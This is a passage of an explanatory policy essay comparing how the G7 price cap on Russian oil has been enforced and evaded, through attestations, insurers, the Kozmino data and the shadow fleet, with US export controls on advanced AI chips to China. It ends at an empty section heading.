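# Oil price cap evasion and the enforcement of AI compute restrictions

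## How the oil price cap and the AI chip controls are meant to work

The oil price cap is a sanction on Russia that took effect on 5 December 2022. It allows companies in the G7 countries, the European Union and Australia (the coalition) to ship, insure or finance Russian crude oil for buyers elsewhere only if the buyer pays no more than a set price, initially $60 a barrel. In October 2022, the United States began to control exports of advanced AI chips. A company that wants to sell the fastest chips to China needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. Both measures use Western firms' strong position in an industry to restrict a rival state, and both depend on private companies to carry them out. Russia has had four years to find ways round the oil cap, so people who argue about whether the chip controls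 can hold often point to Russian oil.

### The embargo and the price cap

The price cap grew out of a wider EU ban on Russian oil. In June 2022, just over three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU adopted its sixth package of sanctions. According to S&P Global (2022), the package required an end to imports of Russian crude within six months and of refined products, such as diesel, within eight. Bulgaria and Croatia received temporary exceptions, and countries that had no alternative to Russian pipeline crude could keep buying it. Hungary and Slovakia pressed to keep the pipeline exemption, and in April 2026, according to S&P Global, the EU still permitted pipeline deliveries. Even so, the European Commission estimates that the embargo covers 90% of the oil the EU was importing from Russia. About half of Russia's oil exports had gone to the EU, which paid €71 billion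 for them in 2021.

The June package also barred European companies from helping to carry Russian oil to other countries, for example by shipping or insuring a cargo bound for India. This was potentially the harsher measure, because companies in the G7 controlled around 90% of the market for the marine insurance that almost all ports and major canals require. The cap is an exception to this ban. Under *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/2367* (2022), the ban does not apply to crude bought at or below the capped price. The Warsaw think tank OSW therefore described the cap, in *Price cap on Russian oil* (2022), as an easing of EU sanctions. Caps on refined products followed on 5 February 2023, set at $100 a barrel for products that sell above crude, such as diesel, and $45 for cheaper ones, such as fuel oil. Shipowners and insurers rely on attestations, which are signed statements passed along the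 supply chain that a cargo was bought within the cap.

The coalition set the cap at $60 a barrel so that Russia would still have a reason to sell. The U.S. Treasury explained in *Limiting Kremlin Revenues and Stabilizing Global Energy Supply with a Price Cap* (2022) that this was above Russia's cost of production and close to what Russia had earned before the war. The EU has since lowered its own cap on crude. Its original rule kept the cap at least 5% below the market price, and a later formula sets it 15% below the average price of Urals, Russia's main export grade, over the previous six months. The cap is now $44.10, as White & Case noted in *EU adopts 21st sanctions package against Russia* (2026). In July 2026 the EU suspended the formula for a year, because the closure of the Strait of Hormuz had pushed up oil prices and the formula would have raised the cap. The European Commission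 explained in *EU adopts 21st package of sanctions against Russia* (2026) that Russia should not benefit from the closure. A full ban on maritime services, which would replace the cap, is waiting for agreement in the G7, as Euronews (2026) reported.

### Why the coalition wanted the oil to keep flowing

Before the sanctions, Russia exported roughly 5 million barrels of crude and more than 2.5 million barrels of refined products a day, according to *Oil Market Interventions and Consequences*, a 2024 commentary by Ben Cahill and Adi Imsirovic for CSIS, a Washington think tank. Buyers cannot quickly replace that much oil, and a shortfall raises the price of every barrel still on sale, including Russia's.

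Sanctions that keep Russian oil off the market can raise Russia's income. At $70 a barrel, the average before the invasion, 7.5 million barrels a day bring in $525 million. If sanctions keep 2 million of those barrels off the market, Russia earns more than before once the price passes about $95, and in 2022 it went above $140. If Russia instead sells all 7.5 million barrels at $60, it loses $75 million a day and importers face no shortage. Daleep Singh (2025) said in his *Statement from Deputy National Security Advisor for International Economics* that the Biden administration had waited until January 2025 to sanction Russian oil more directly because, in a tight market, lower exports would probably have raised both Russia's income and American petrol prices.

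Economists had reached a similar view before the cap took effect. *Quantity restrictions and price discounts on Russian oil* (Wachtmeister, Gars and Spiro, 2022) used a model to compare a forced discount with a limit on export volume. The discount put more of the burden on Russia and less on importers, who gained on balance because they kept money that would have gone to Russia. A large weakness of the model was that Russia might refuse to sell at the lower price, which would cause the supply cut that everyone wanted to avoid. Some analysts warned in 2022 that oil could reach $380 a barrel if Russia retaliated this way.

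That did not happen, and a cap may even have the opposite effect. A large producer sometimes holds back oil to raise the price, but this gains it nothing if the price it receives cannot rise. *The economics of sanctioning a petrostate* (American Economic Association, 2026) discusses work by Simon Johnson, Lukasz Rachel and Catherine Wolfram, who argue that a cap can therefore raise output and lower world prices when producers have market power and face uncertainty, though this depends heavily on tight enforcement.

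The designers did not expect every buyer to join. According to *Remarks by Assistant Secretary Elizabeth Rosenberg at the ACI Annual Conference* (2022), the Treasury expected buyers who wanted reliable Western ships and insurance to hold Russia to the cap. Buyers who did without them, in China or India for instance, would know that Russia had few other customers and would bargain the price down. On this account, the cap could lower Russia's income even on cargoes to which it did not legally apply.

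### The US controls on AI chips

A data-centre AI chip is a processor built to do a huge number of simple calculations at once. It mostly multiplies pairs of numbers and adds up the results, which is the bulk of the work in a neural network. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type originally developed for video games. Developers link thousands of them to train a large model and use many more to run it for customers. The total computing capacity available to a company or country is called compute.

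US controls on China at first targeted individual companies. The first Trump administration cut the telecoms firms ZTE and Huawei off from American technology, and in October 2022 the Biden administration restricted advanced chips as a class, along with the equipment for making them. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, which compares the controls with the Western embargo on technology for the Soviet bloc, traces this expansion, which continued when the second Trump administration added eighty more Chinese firms to the Entity List (a list of foreign parties that nobody may export controlled items to without a licence). The controls also cover chips made abroad with American technology. Without that provision they would achieve little, since the most advanced factories are in Taiwan.

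BIS draws the line between controlled and uncontrolled chips chiefly by total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (length in bits of the numbers used)

The factor of 2 accounts for the two operations in each step, a multiplication and an addition. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2023, performs about 495 trillion such steps a second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800, which is more than three times the main threshold of 4,800 in the October 2023 rules. A second, lower threshold covers chips with high performance for their area, because a buyer could otherwise combine several of them to replace one large chip.

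TPP measures the performance of a single chip, but the controls are meant to limit total compute. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), describes the aim as limiting Chinese companies' access to the compute they need to develop and deploy frontier AI models, for civilian as well as military purposes. A hundred thousand H100s in one company matter far more for that aim than a few hundred in a university laboratory. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access, meaning the use of chips in another country over a network, does apply to the total, with a threshold of 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s.

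### What differs between oil and chips

The price cap is meant to reduce what Russia earns from selling oil, so a discount on Russian oil serves that aim even if every barrel is delivered. The chip controls are meant to limit how much computing hardware Chinese buyers own and use. A high black-market price serves that aim only if it leads them to buy less, because a company that pays 50% more for smuggled servers still has the servers.

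The two policies also give businesses outside the coalition opposite incentives. An Indian refiner who insists on a lower price for Russian crude makes money and helps the coalition, and Rosenberg said the price cap was built on that self-interest. Traders and data-centre owners in third countries have no such reason to support the chip controls, because they earn more with every chip that goes to China. The clearest commercial winners from the controls are Chinese chip designers, whose home market is protected from Nvidia.

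Oil is used up within weeks or months of its sale, but AI chips stay in use for years, and the large cloud companies write off their servers over five or six years. If 10,000 chips a month reach China unlawfully for a year and the United States then stops the smuggling completely, the 120,000 chips already there keep working, though newer models gradually overtake them. If the coalition stops an oil evasion scheme after a year, Russia keeps what it has earned, but the next month's exports are fully subject to the cap again. A remedy that takes two years to work is therefore much less useful for chips than for oil. However, because chips stay in use for so long, enforcers may have later chances to find them or to cut off the repairs and software they may need.

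Chips are far easier to hide than oil because they are worth much more per kilogram. A barrel of crude weighs about 138 kilograms and costs $44.10 at the EU's cap. Nvidia's DGX H100, a server with eight H100 chips, weighs about 130 kilograms and cost roughly $300,000 in 2023, as much as 6,800 barrels. The cargo of a medium-sized tanker, some 700,000 barrels, is worth about as much as a hundred of these servers, which a single lorry could carry. The tanker is longer than two football pitches and has to pass through straits where it can easily be seen.

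Chips have far fewer major suppliers than oil, which should make them easier to control. Many countries export oil, and Russia is one of the largest exporters. For chips, the researcher Erich Grunewald gave approximate market shares in 2025 of 90% for Nvidia in data-centre GPUs, 90% for the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in the most advanced logic chips, and 100% for the Dutch company ASML in the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Yet the coalition also started with about 90% of the marine insurance market, and Russia still bought hundreds of old tankers and found insurance elsewhere. A high market share gives control only while substitutes are hard to obtain. Russia could buy second-hand ships within months, whereas China has been trying to build its own advanced lithography machines for more than twenty years.

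### Breaking a rule, trading elsewhere and getting a waiver

Some sales of Russian oil or American chips to the wrong customer are legal, though people often call them all leaks. Under the $60 cap, a trader who bought a cargo at $70 a barrel and signed an attestation for $58, so that a Greek shipowner would carry it, broke the law. An Indian refiner who paid $70 and used a ship, an insurer and a bank from outside the coalition broke no coalition rule. The U.S. Treasury had named this as an option for importers, and expected it to be expensive and unreliable.

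Governments also permit some of the trade that they normally forbid. In March 2026, when conflict in the Middle East disrupted supplies, the US Treasury allowed Russian oil already loaded on ships to be sold and delivered until 11 April (Cleary Trade Watch, *OFAC Issues Temporary Reprieve for Certain Russian-Origin Crude Oil Shipments*, 2026). By 17 June a waiver for Russian seaborne crude had lapsed for the third time (The Moscow Times, *White House Allows Russian Oil Sanctions Waiver to Expire for Third Time*, 2026). In October the Treasury issued another waiver, for Russian diesel, that runs until April 2027, and three Democratic senators protested that it weakened the pressure on Moscow (*U.S. authorizes Russian diesel transactions through April 2027*, 2026).

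Chips reach China by similar routes. A reseller who names a customer in Malaysia but sends the servers on to Shanghai commits diversion, which is a crime. For years, Chinese companies could also rent the same chips in foreign data centres, though BIS and some lawyers now disagree about whether this was legal. BIS may also license a sale, which makes it lawful. Customs officers and prosecutors can act against forged papers, but stopping lawful trade requires a government to change the law or put pressure on foreign firms. Licences and waivers come from the same government that imposed the restriction.

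### The argument on the Effective Altruism Forum

In a 2025 exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about using evidence and argument to do good, participants disagreed about what Russian oil implies for chips. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* argued that controlling chip production would come too late if powerful AI was near, and that if it was far off, whoever used AI best would have the advantage. One of its examples was Russian oil, which still reached buyers in India and China despite sanctions. In the discussion, the writer added that Chinese companies would also get round chip embargoes, by smuggling or by renting through intermediaries.

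A commenter named Peter, who works on chip export policy, agreed that the oil sanctions leaked but argued that they still cost Russia money. Its oil sold for $15 to $20 a barrel less than Brent, the international benchmark, throughout 2024 and 2025, and it spent heavily on ships and longer routes. He said that chip controls need not stop every chip either. If the United States kept ten times as much compute as China, it could run ten times as many AI agents even if the two countries' models were equally good. He added that chips are easier to control than oil because so few companies can make them. The author objected that oil production also requires long development and hard-won know-how. Grunewald replied with the market shares above, and the author countered that Standard Oil and the later "Seven Sisters" oil companies had once held comparable power.

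Grunewald's other arguments shifted the author's view further, especially those about how soon a chip shortage would affect AI development and why renting chips is a poor substitute for owning them. In an addendum to the post, the author concedes that chip export controls probably do matter but keeps the original thesis about chip production.

The $15 to $20 figure is weaker evidence than it first seems. Cahill and Imsirovic attributed the Urals discount mainly to higher shipping costs and judged that the embargo had hurt Russia more than the cap had. If they are right, the discount is good evidence that losing the nearest customer is expensive, but poor evidence that anyone enforced the cap. A lower price for the seller also does not translate directly into fewer chips for the buyer. The example of oil reaching India and China does not show how well a ban on chip sales to China would hold,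 because much of that oil was never under an embargo there.

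## The price cap enforced through insurers and shipowners

Coalition governments have no inspectors at Russian ports, so they enforce the price cap through the companies that carry, finance and insure the oil. Most of these companies never see the price, so they rely on attestations that the oil was sold at or below the cap.

### One cargo, from trader to insurer

Suppose that in early 2023 a trading company in Dubai buys 700,000 barrels of crude at Kozmino, Russia's main oil port on the Pacific, and sends them to China. It hires a Greek-owned tanker with liability insurance from London. The trader negotiated the purchase and knows the price. The shipowner and the insurer took no part in the sale, as is normal.

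The U.S. Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC (2023), sorts companies by what they usually know about the oil's price. Traders and commodity brokers must keep invoices, contracts or proof of payment. Ship's agents, customs brokers and banks that finance a particular cargo must ask for such documents where practicable, and otherwise may accept an attestation. Shipowners, insurers and flag registries need only the attestation. Reinsurers, who take over part of the insurers' risk, need only a policy clause that excludes trade in breach of sanctions. Britain's sanctions office, OFSI, describes a very similar scheme in its *UK Maritime Services Ban and Oil Price Cap Industry Guidance*.

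In the example, the Dubai trader signs an attestation for the shipowner, and the shipowner signs one for the insurer. OFAC's sample wording lets a company attest either that it holds price information or that it has obtained another party's attestation, so the shipowner's statement can rest entirely on the trader's. Attestations were very general at first, but since a revision in December 2023, OFAC has expected a new one for every loading. The shipowner must obtain it before loading and the insurer within 30 days after it. A tanker from Kozmino can easily unload in China before the insurer's deadline.

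OFAC offers a "safe harbour" to companies that follow the procedure in good faith, and will not penalise them for a false attestation unless they knew, or had reason to know, that it was false. If a customer refuses to provide the required documents, the company must report this to OFAC and stop doing business with that customer. British law looks stricter, because OFSI can fine a company that did not know it was breaking the rule, but OFSI does not expect to act against anyone who completed the attestation process and made appropriate checks.

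Without such protection, many shipowners and insurers would probably have stopped handling Russian oil, which the coalition wanted to avoid. But the protection leaves the trader as the main person to punish for a lie, and the trader in this example is in Dubai. OFAC can act against foreigners who deceive American service providers, but fining a small trading company in the Gulf is much harder than fining an insurer in London.

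### Why the coalition relied on insurers

A loaded tanker can cause damage worth many times the value of the ship, so owners buy protection and indemnity (P&I) insurance, which covers oil spills, collisions and wrecks. Most get it from P&I clubs, through which shipowners insure one another. Few companies can bear risks of this size, as the London think tank Chatham House points out, which helps explain the coalition's hold on the market. When the cap began, British insurers covered a very large part of the world's tankers, according to *The Case for a Transport Ban on Russian Oil*, a policy brief from the FREE network of economics institutes. More than 80% of Russia's seaborne oil exports had depended on some Western service.

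Most ports require P&I cover, so losing it costs an owner far more than the freight on one cargo. This gives insurers great power over shipowners, but they cannot easily use it during a voyage. OFSI does not consider it reasonable to withdraw insurance immediately over a breach discovered while the tanker is at sea. The ship may first sail to a port, because an uninsured tanker full of crude is a danger to every coast it passes.

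The arrangement's weakness is that insurers can punish violations but have little information about them. Traders have that information, and those based outside the coalition have little to fear from breaking the cap.

### How sellers broke the rule

The simplest way to evade the cap is to sign a false attestation. Oil from Kozmino sold for about $73 a barrel in early 2023, or about $13 above the $60 cap. On a cargo of 700,000 barrels, that comes to about $9 million, so a trader had a strong reason to lie.

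Sellers can also move part of the price into other charges. The cap covers only the oil, and the buyer pays for freight and insurance separately. If the oil is worth $73 and the freight costs $5, the seller can invoice $59 for the oil and $19 for the freight, and the buyer still pays $78 in total. Chatham House says the excess can flow to offshore companies with informal links to the Russian state, which may spend it on embargoed components or covert operations abroad. OFAC treats commercially unreasonable freight charges as a sign of evasion. Under the December 2023 revision, traders must keep an itemised record of these costs, and shipowners and insurers must require their customers to provide it on request. An investigator can compare the record with normal freight rates only if someone has requested it.

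A third method is to sell to an affiliated company. The cap applies until the oil clears customs outside Russia, so a trader who resells a cargo at sea for more than the cap breaks the rule if the voyage uses coalition services. Once the oil is ashore, the owner may sell it at any price. Diesel that a foreign refinery makes from Russian oil no longer counts as Russian, so a Russian company with a stake in the refinery can sell crude to it below the cap and share in the profit on the diesel. Chatham House gives the example of Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Rosneft, Russia's largest oil company. Much of this is legal under the cap, though it clearly defeats the cap's purpose.

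### The evidence from Kozmino

Kozmino gave researchers an unusual chance to measure false attestations. The port's crude, called ESPO after the pipeline that supplies it, goes mainly to China, which never joined the embargo. ESPO therefore stayed well above the $60 cap in early 2023, while crude from the Baltic and Black Sea ports sold for $44 to $48. Exporters at those ports had no need to lie about the price, but almost any cargo that left Kozmino on a tanker with coalition insurance was suspect.

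*Russian Oil Exports Under International Sanctions* (Hilgenstock, Ribakova and colleagues, 2023), from the KSE Institute at the Kyiv School of Economics, combined price and shipping data for January to March 2023. The prices came from records of individual sales, obtained from Russian authorities, trading partners, commercial data firms and other sources. They excluded freight, so high shipping costs cannot explain why they were above the cap. The shipping data covered tanker voyages and each vessel's owner and P&I insurer.

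More than 95% of the oil sold for over $60 a barrel. About 51% of it travelled on tankers with a coalition owner, coalition P&I insurance or both. Insurance was the more common link, since about 40% of the oil was on ships that had coalition insurance but an owner outside the coalition.

The researchers had difficulty matching sales to voyages. Their price records covered 61.7 million barrels and their voyages 73 million, and some of the insurance information may have been out of date. But the totals show a minimum level of violation even without matching. A follow-up paper extended the period to April, and Global Trade Review's *Western involvement in Russian oil trade “significant” despite price cap* gives the figures. Tankers carried about 103 million barrels, just under half of them with coalition services, and nearly 77 million barrels sold above $60. Roughly 53 million barrels therefore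 travelled without coalition services. Even if all of those sold above $60, about 24 million other barrels sold above that price must have used coalition ships or insurance. Bruegel's version of the paper concludes that buyers probably falsified their records.

Hilgenstock and colleagues also listed the thirteen main buyers of Kozmino oil above the cap. Nine were in the United Arab Emirates, three in Hong Kong and one in Singapore. Two of them, Litasco Middle East and Lukoil Asia Pacific, belonged to the Russian oil company Lukoil. Buying above $60 was legal for all thirteen as long as they used no coalition services, and the data could not show which buyers had used them.

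The U.S. Treasury published a warning about the port of Kozmino on 17 April 2023 (gCaptain, 2023). The KSE Institute (2023) still found expensive ESPO cargoes using Western services in May. *The Impact of the 2022 Oil Embargo and Price Cap* (Kilian, Rapson and Schipper, 2024) cites an estimate that only 12% of the port's crude travelled with Western insurance by June. ESPO stayed above the $60 cap throughout 2023. If these figures are comparable, coalition insurers largely stopped covering the port's cargoes within months, and the sellers found other ships and kept selling above the cap.

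### False papers since then, and the penalties

The extent of fraud across the whole trade is much less certain. FREE Policy Briefs reported that about 35% of shipments were officially compliant in October 2025, but that a large part of these probably relied on fraudulent paperwork. The brief does not calculate how large that part was, and it cites the 2023 study of Kozmino as evidence of fraud.

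The incentive to lie also depends on the oil price. In May 2025 every Russian crude grade was selling below the $60 cap, so sellers lost nothing by attesting honestly. After Britain and the EU lowered their caps to $47.60 in September 2025, a trader who had paid $55 would have had to lie to get a British insurer, though that price had been under the cap in August.

The penalties look severe on paper. OFSI can fine a violator £1 million or half the value of the breach, whichever is greater, which would be about $25 million for a $51 million cargo from Kozmino. The EU could bar a foreign-flagged ship that had deliberately broken the cap from European insurance and finance, but at first only for 90 days. Hilgenstock and colleagues asked for at least 180 days, and for audits that concentrated on risky routes. They also noted that the EU leaves enforcement mainly to its member states, which had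 no common enforcement authority.

Kilian and colleagues describe enforcement in 2023 as sporadic at best and found that efforts to tighten it late that year had limited success. The big change came in January 2025, when the United States sanctioned more than 180 vessels and associated companies. This avoided the price cap's main weakness, because officials could sanction a tanker without proving who in the chain had signed a false attestation.

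### What lowered the price of Russian oil

Russia sold its oil at a large discount after the invasion, and officials often credited the cap. Economists have tried to separate the cap's effect from those of the embargo and the war.

Babina, Hilgenstock and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Impact of International Sanctions on Russian Oil Exports*, used Russian customs data to compare export routes. The same cap applied to every port, but the embargo hit mainly the western ones, where Europeans had been the chief customers. Russia redirected its crude to India, China and Turkey, and had to accept large discounts where European demand had fallen. The customs data covered only the first four weeks of the cap. The same five researchers and Nataliia Shapoval then extended the work to March 2023 in the study that covers Kozmino. They found that between November and March, the price of oil leaving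 through the Baltic, the Black Sea and the Druzhba pipeline to central Europe fell by $24.39 a barrel. The price on the Pacific coast and the pipeline to China fell by $10.57, about as much as the world price. They concluded that the embargo had caused the extra discount in the west.

This is good evidence, though the two coasts differ in other ways. Oil from the Baltic travels much further to Asia than oil from Kozmino, so exporters there needed more tankers and may have relied more on coalition services. But their oil was selling far below $60, so the cap did not stop them from using those services.

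In work published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Kilian, Rapson and Schipper measured the change in the Urals discount from January 2022, before the invasion. Urals then sold at Russian ports for about $2 less than delivered oil in Europe. By March 2023 the discount against Brent was $34, an increase of $32. They estimated the cost of the longer voyages by comparing the price at Russian ports with the price on delivery. The difference was about $2 for Rotterdam in January 2022 and $17 for India in March 2023. They therefore attributed $15 of the increase to transport, which left $17 to be explained.

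They attributed it to India's bargaining power, since India was the only large customer left for Urals. To test whether this was plausible, they built a model with one competitive world market before the war and three markets afterwards: Urals sold to India, ESPO sold to China, and all other oil. The model contains a measure of buyer power that is 1 when a buyer has no influence on the price and 0.5 when it fully exploits its position as the only buyer. Values of 0.87 for India and 0.83 for China were enough to reproduce the prices of March 2023. Neither country needed anything close to complete control of its market. The model divides the fall in the export price as follows:

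| Cause of the fall, January 2022 to March 2023 | Urals, $ a barrel | ESPO, $ a barrel |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in world supply and demand | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Higher transport costs | 15.7 | 3.3 |
| Buyers' market power | 18.7 | 7.9 |
| Total | 42.4 | 19.2 |

The model leaves out the cap, so it shows that the discount could have arisen without one but does not measure the cap's effect. Kilian and colleagues argue separately that dropping the cap would have made little difference to the price. When Urals sold below $60, exporters could use Western services freely, just as they could have with no cap. When it sold above $60, they either used other ships or broke the rule. Kilian and colleagues accept that the cap mattered in persuading the EU to relax its original ban on maritime services. It also led Russia to spend money on tankers.

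The least secure part of Kilian and colleagues' account is the $17 they attribute to market power, because it is what remains after transport. Other economists have suggested that Russian companies recovered some of the discount through inflated freight, and the Kozmino researchers raised the same possibility when gCaptain reported that Urals cost about $18 more on arrival than at export. Kilian and colleagues object that a company evading a $60 cap would declare a price just below $60, whereas Urals was selling at about $44. But some owners may have wanted as much of the money as possible outside Russia, whatever the cap was. To support their market power explanation, Kilian and colleagues cite Indian import prices. Before the invasion, Urals cost India $3 a barrel more than its other imported oil, and from March 2022 it cost $6 less. This $9 swing covers about half of the $17 and happened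 before the cap existed.

If affiliates kept part of the freight, the discount overstates what Russia lost. According to market reports, freight from Russia to India had risen by $8 to $16 a barrel by December 2022, which suggests that most of the $15 could be real transport cost.

The 2026 preprint *Why the G7 Oil Price Cap Failed* uses a much longer record, with daily prices and 25,399 cargoes from January 2020 to January 2026. Its event study measures how far prices moved from their normal pattern around particular dates. The gap between Brent and Urals widened by $22.35 a barrel around the outbreak of war, and later sanctions announcements had no significant effect. The gap narrowed again under the cap. The preprint attributes this narrowing to a war premium that halves every 2.4 years. It also compares Pacific with Atlantic ports and finds that the embargo alone probably did not drive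 the narrowing. These results are associations, because the study has no experiment or natural comparison group that could establish the cause.

The studies disagree less than they appear to. They measure from different starting points. The average discount was already almost $20 in November 2022, so a comparison that begins then misses most of what Kilian and colleagues count. The studies also classify much the same cause differently. Many refiners and traders stopped buying Russian oil within weeks of the invasion, well before the EU banned it. In the preprint, this is part of the effect of the war, while Kilian and colleagues group it with the embargo as a restriction on imports. They estimate that in mid-2022, with only voluntary restrictions in place, Russia's crude revenue was as much as 36% below the level implied by world prices. After the formal measures began, the average shortfall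 was only 7 percentage points larger than in November.

An event study is also bad at detecting the effect of a measure that traders expect. They had known about the embargo for six months when it took effect, so the lack of a jump in December 2022 does not prove that the embargo had no effect.

None of the studies finds that the cap itself did much to lower the price. European buyers' withdrawal, at first voluntary and later required by law, is the best-supported explanation for most of the discount. The preprint estimates that Russia has lost $87 billion to $130 billion in total since the invasion, of which it recovered only about $2.2 billion by using more tankers outside the coalition's reach. Those tankers could replace Western transport but could not bring back the nearby European buyers.

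### The cap and the services ban in 2026

Verhelst and Munster (2026) reported in *Greek gas concession unlocks EU’s Russia sanctions package* that governments froze the EU's cap in July, when it was due to rise from $44.10, its level since early 2026. Under the EU's formula, the rise that was due means the average price of Urals had passed roughly $52. A seller who wanted to use European ships or insurance honestly would have had to accept at least $8 a barrel less than that average, and more if prices kept rising.

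In October 2026, tankers with an owner or insurer in the G7 or allied countries still carried 37% of Russia's seaborne oil, and sanctioned tankers carried another 60%. These figures come from the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), an independent research organisation (Wickenden, 2026, *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions*). The 37% includes refined products, which have their own caps, so it does not measure how much oil moved in breach of the rules. Russia earned €352 million a day from seaborne crude that month, more than in any other month since at least January 2022. Oil prices had risen sharply that year, and the cap did not prevent Russia from profiting.

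CREA estimates that a cap of $30 on crude, with lower caps on products, would have cut Russia's seaborne oil revenue by 25%, or €3.4 billion, in October if fully enforced. If the whole loss fell on the 37% of oil carried by coalition-linked tankers, those cargoes would have lost about two-thirds of their value. Sellers would then have a strong incentive to move them to other ships.

In *The Dynamics of Evasion*, Cardoso, Salant and Daubanes (2025) model Russia's response as it keeps adding ships that use no Western services. In their model, a lower cap or stricter enforcement hurts Russia less than a looser policy would. When the cap is lowered, Russia exports less oil on Western ships, so the world price rises and Russia earns more on the oil it carries on its own ships. In a summary for FREE Policy Briefs, they calculate that Russia would stop using Western services if the cap were below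 $34. On that view, CREA's $30 cap would work as a ban on those services, and whether it hurt Russia would depend on how much extra oil other producers supplied.

Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, proposed a full ban on maritime services early in 2026, but it was still stalled in August, Euronews reported. EU shipping countries worry about losing business to competitors. When the EU discussed a similar ban on shipping Russian gas, Greece argued that it would not work because owners could register their vessels elsewhere.

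A ban would remove the need for attestations, since the service would be illegal at any price. *The Case for a Transport Ban on Russian Oil*, from FREE Policy Briefs, goes further and proposes that the EU exclude every tanker that carries Russian oil from European ports and trade. Authorities would only need to know that a ship had called at a Russian port. About 46% of Russia's seaborne oil leaves through the Baltic, where European countries can watch it. Shipowners would have to choose between Russian oil, which makes up about 10% of the world's seaborne oil trade, and trade with the EU, which makes up about 23%. Those who chose Russia would ask for higher freight rates, and an extra $5 a barrel would cost Russia about 0.5% of its GDP.

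The brief assumes that Russia would pay the higher freight and keep exporting, because its profit margins are large. Cardoso and colleagues instead expect a ban to reduce exports and raise the world price. The two forecasts differ mainly on how easily Russia could find other tankers for the third of its oil that still relies on the coalition.

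## Russia's shadow fleet

The price cap applies only to coalition companies, so it does not cover oil shipped without them. Since 2022 Russia has built a system for transporting such oil. Its core is the shadow fleet. These tankers, mostly old and with obscure owners, carry sanctioned oil without coalition shipping, insurance or finance.

### Buying the tankers

A shadow fleet existed before 2022 because Iran and Venezuela had been selling oil under US sanctions for years. *Russia's Shadow Fleet under Pressure* (Kaca and Pastucha, 2026) estimates that it grew from about 600 tankers before 2022 to 1,480 in December 2025, and that Russia uses about 700 of them. In 2022 Russia chartered some of the existing ships and used the 84 tankers of its state shipping company, Sovcomflot, while Greek and Cypriot owners carried much of the rest of its oil. After the cap and the embargo took effect, buyers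 linked to Russia bought more than 600 old tankers.

Many of these ships came from the ordinary commercial fleet, and Greek owners were among the main sellers. A tanker's economic life is usually about 20 years, because reputable insurers and many customers avoid older ships. An 18-year-old tanker would normally be worth little more than scrap within a few years. Buyers who did not need those insurers or customers offered far more, so shipowners in coalition countries profited from the evasion of their own governments' policy. Since December 2023 the EU has banned tanker sales to Russia and required owners to report sales to most other countries. Kaca and Pastucha want European governments to go further and prohibit or closely supervise sales to a list of high-risk countries.

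*A Theory of Price Caps on Non-Renewable Resources* (Johnson, Rachel and Wolfram, 2023) cites an estimate that the share of Russian oil exported outside the cap rose from 20% in April 2022 to 67% in August 2024, and that Russia spent about $10 billion on its shadow fleet. By April 2024, according to an estimate that Kaca and Pastucha quote, the fleet carried 83% of Russia's seaborne crude but only 46% of its refined products. The cap on diesel and petrol was well above their market price, as Chatham House notes, so sellers of those fuels had little reason to give up Western ships.

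### Who owns and insures them

Chains of shell companies, which do little except hold an asset, own most of the tankers. A buyer might set up one company to own a single ship, hire a manager in another country and register the ship in a third. Outsiders often cannot find out who controls a shadow tanker, whereas they usually can with respectable shipowners, who also put each ship in its own company to limit their losses. Some controllers are known. Sovcomflot works through several subsidiaries, and Kaca and Pastucha report that 2Rivers, an oil-trading group based in the United Arab Emirates, controls a large proportion of the ships. In October 2026 Chinese managers handled 39% of the fleet's exports and Russian managers 26%, according to KSE Institute's *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (2026).

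Russian insurers replaced some of the Western coverage. Ingosstrakh, a former state insurer, covered Sovcomflot's ships. In October 2026, 78 of the 184 shadow tankers that carried Russian oil, or 42%, had Russian insurance. The rest had insurers elsewhere, unknown insurers or none. Chatham House says many shadow tankers sail with "mere paper certificates" from obscure firms reinsured by unreliable companies.

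A tanker's owner can use an insurance certificate as long as ports and canals accept it, but it protects others only if the insurer pays after a spill. International rules require the owner to insure against oil pollution up to a limit that rises with the size of the ship and is between $50 million and $60 million for a medium-sized tanker. An international fund, paid for by companies that receive oil in its member countries, covers further damage up to a total of nearly $300 million. Most Baltic countries also belong to a supplementary fund that raises the total to about $1 billion. If the insurer cannot pay and the owner is a shell company whose only asset was the sunken ship, the funds must also cover the owner's share. A coastal state pays for whatever exceeds the limits, and may have to pay for the clean-up long before compensation arrives. Kaca and Pastucha expect that a serious accident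 could cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

### When a tanker pays for itself

Russia was willing to buy so many ships because a tanker could quickly pay for itself. Suppose oil sells for $70 a barrel at the Russian port and the cap is $60. A seller with its own tanker earns $10 more per barrel than one who uses Western services and obeys the cap. For a tanker carrying 730,000 barrels, that is $7.3 million a voyage, so a $40 million tanker would pay for itself in five or six voyages, ignoring extra costs.

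The result depends on the gap between the market price and the cap. This table gives the number of voyages needed to recover $40 million under the original cap and two later EU caps:

| Price at the Russian port | Cap of $60 | Cap of $47.60 | Cap of $44.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $55 | never | 7.4 | 5.0 |
| $70 | 5.5 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| $80 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

When oil sells for $55, nobody has a reason to buy a tanker to evade a $60 cap, but if the cap is cut to $47.60, the tanker pays for itself within eight voyages. The payback time also depends on distance. A round trip from the Baltic to India takes roughly two and a half months, so 5.5 voyages take over a year. A tanker sailing from Kozmino to northern China could make the same number in about four months.

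If poorer insurance, delays and nervous buyers cost $5 a barrel, the gain in the first example halves and the owner needs 11 voyages to recover the price of the ship. But $40 million may be more than Russia usually paid for a tanker. Ten billion dollars spread over 600 ships is about $17 million each, though many of those ships were smaller and the two figures come from different sources.

The example also assumes that the seller would otherwise obey the cap. A trader who can safely sign a false attestation earns the same extra $10 using a Greek tanker, without having to buy a shadow tanker. Strict enforcement therefore makes shadow tankers more valuable.

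### A model in which the fleet grows

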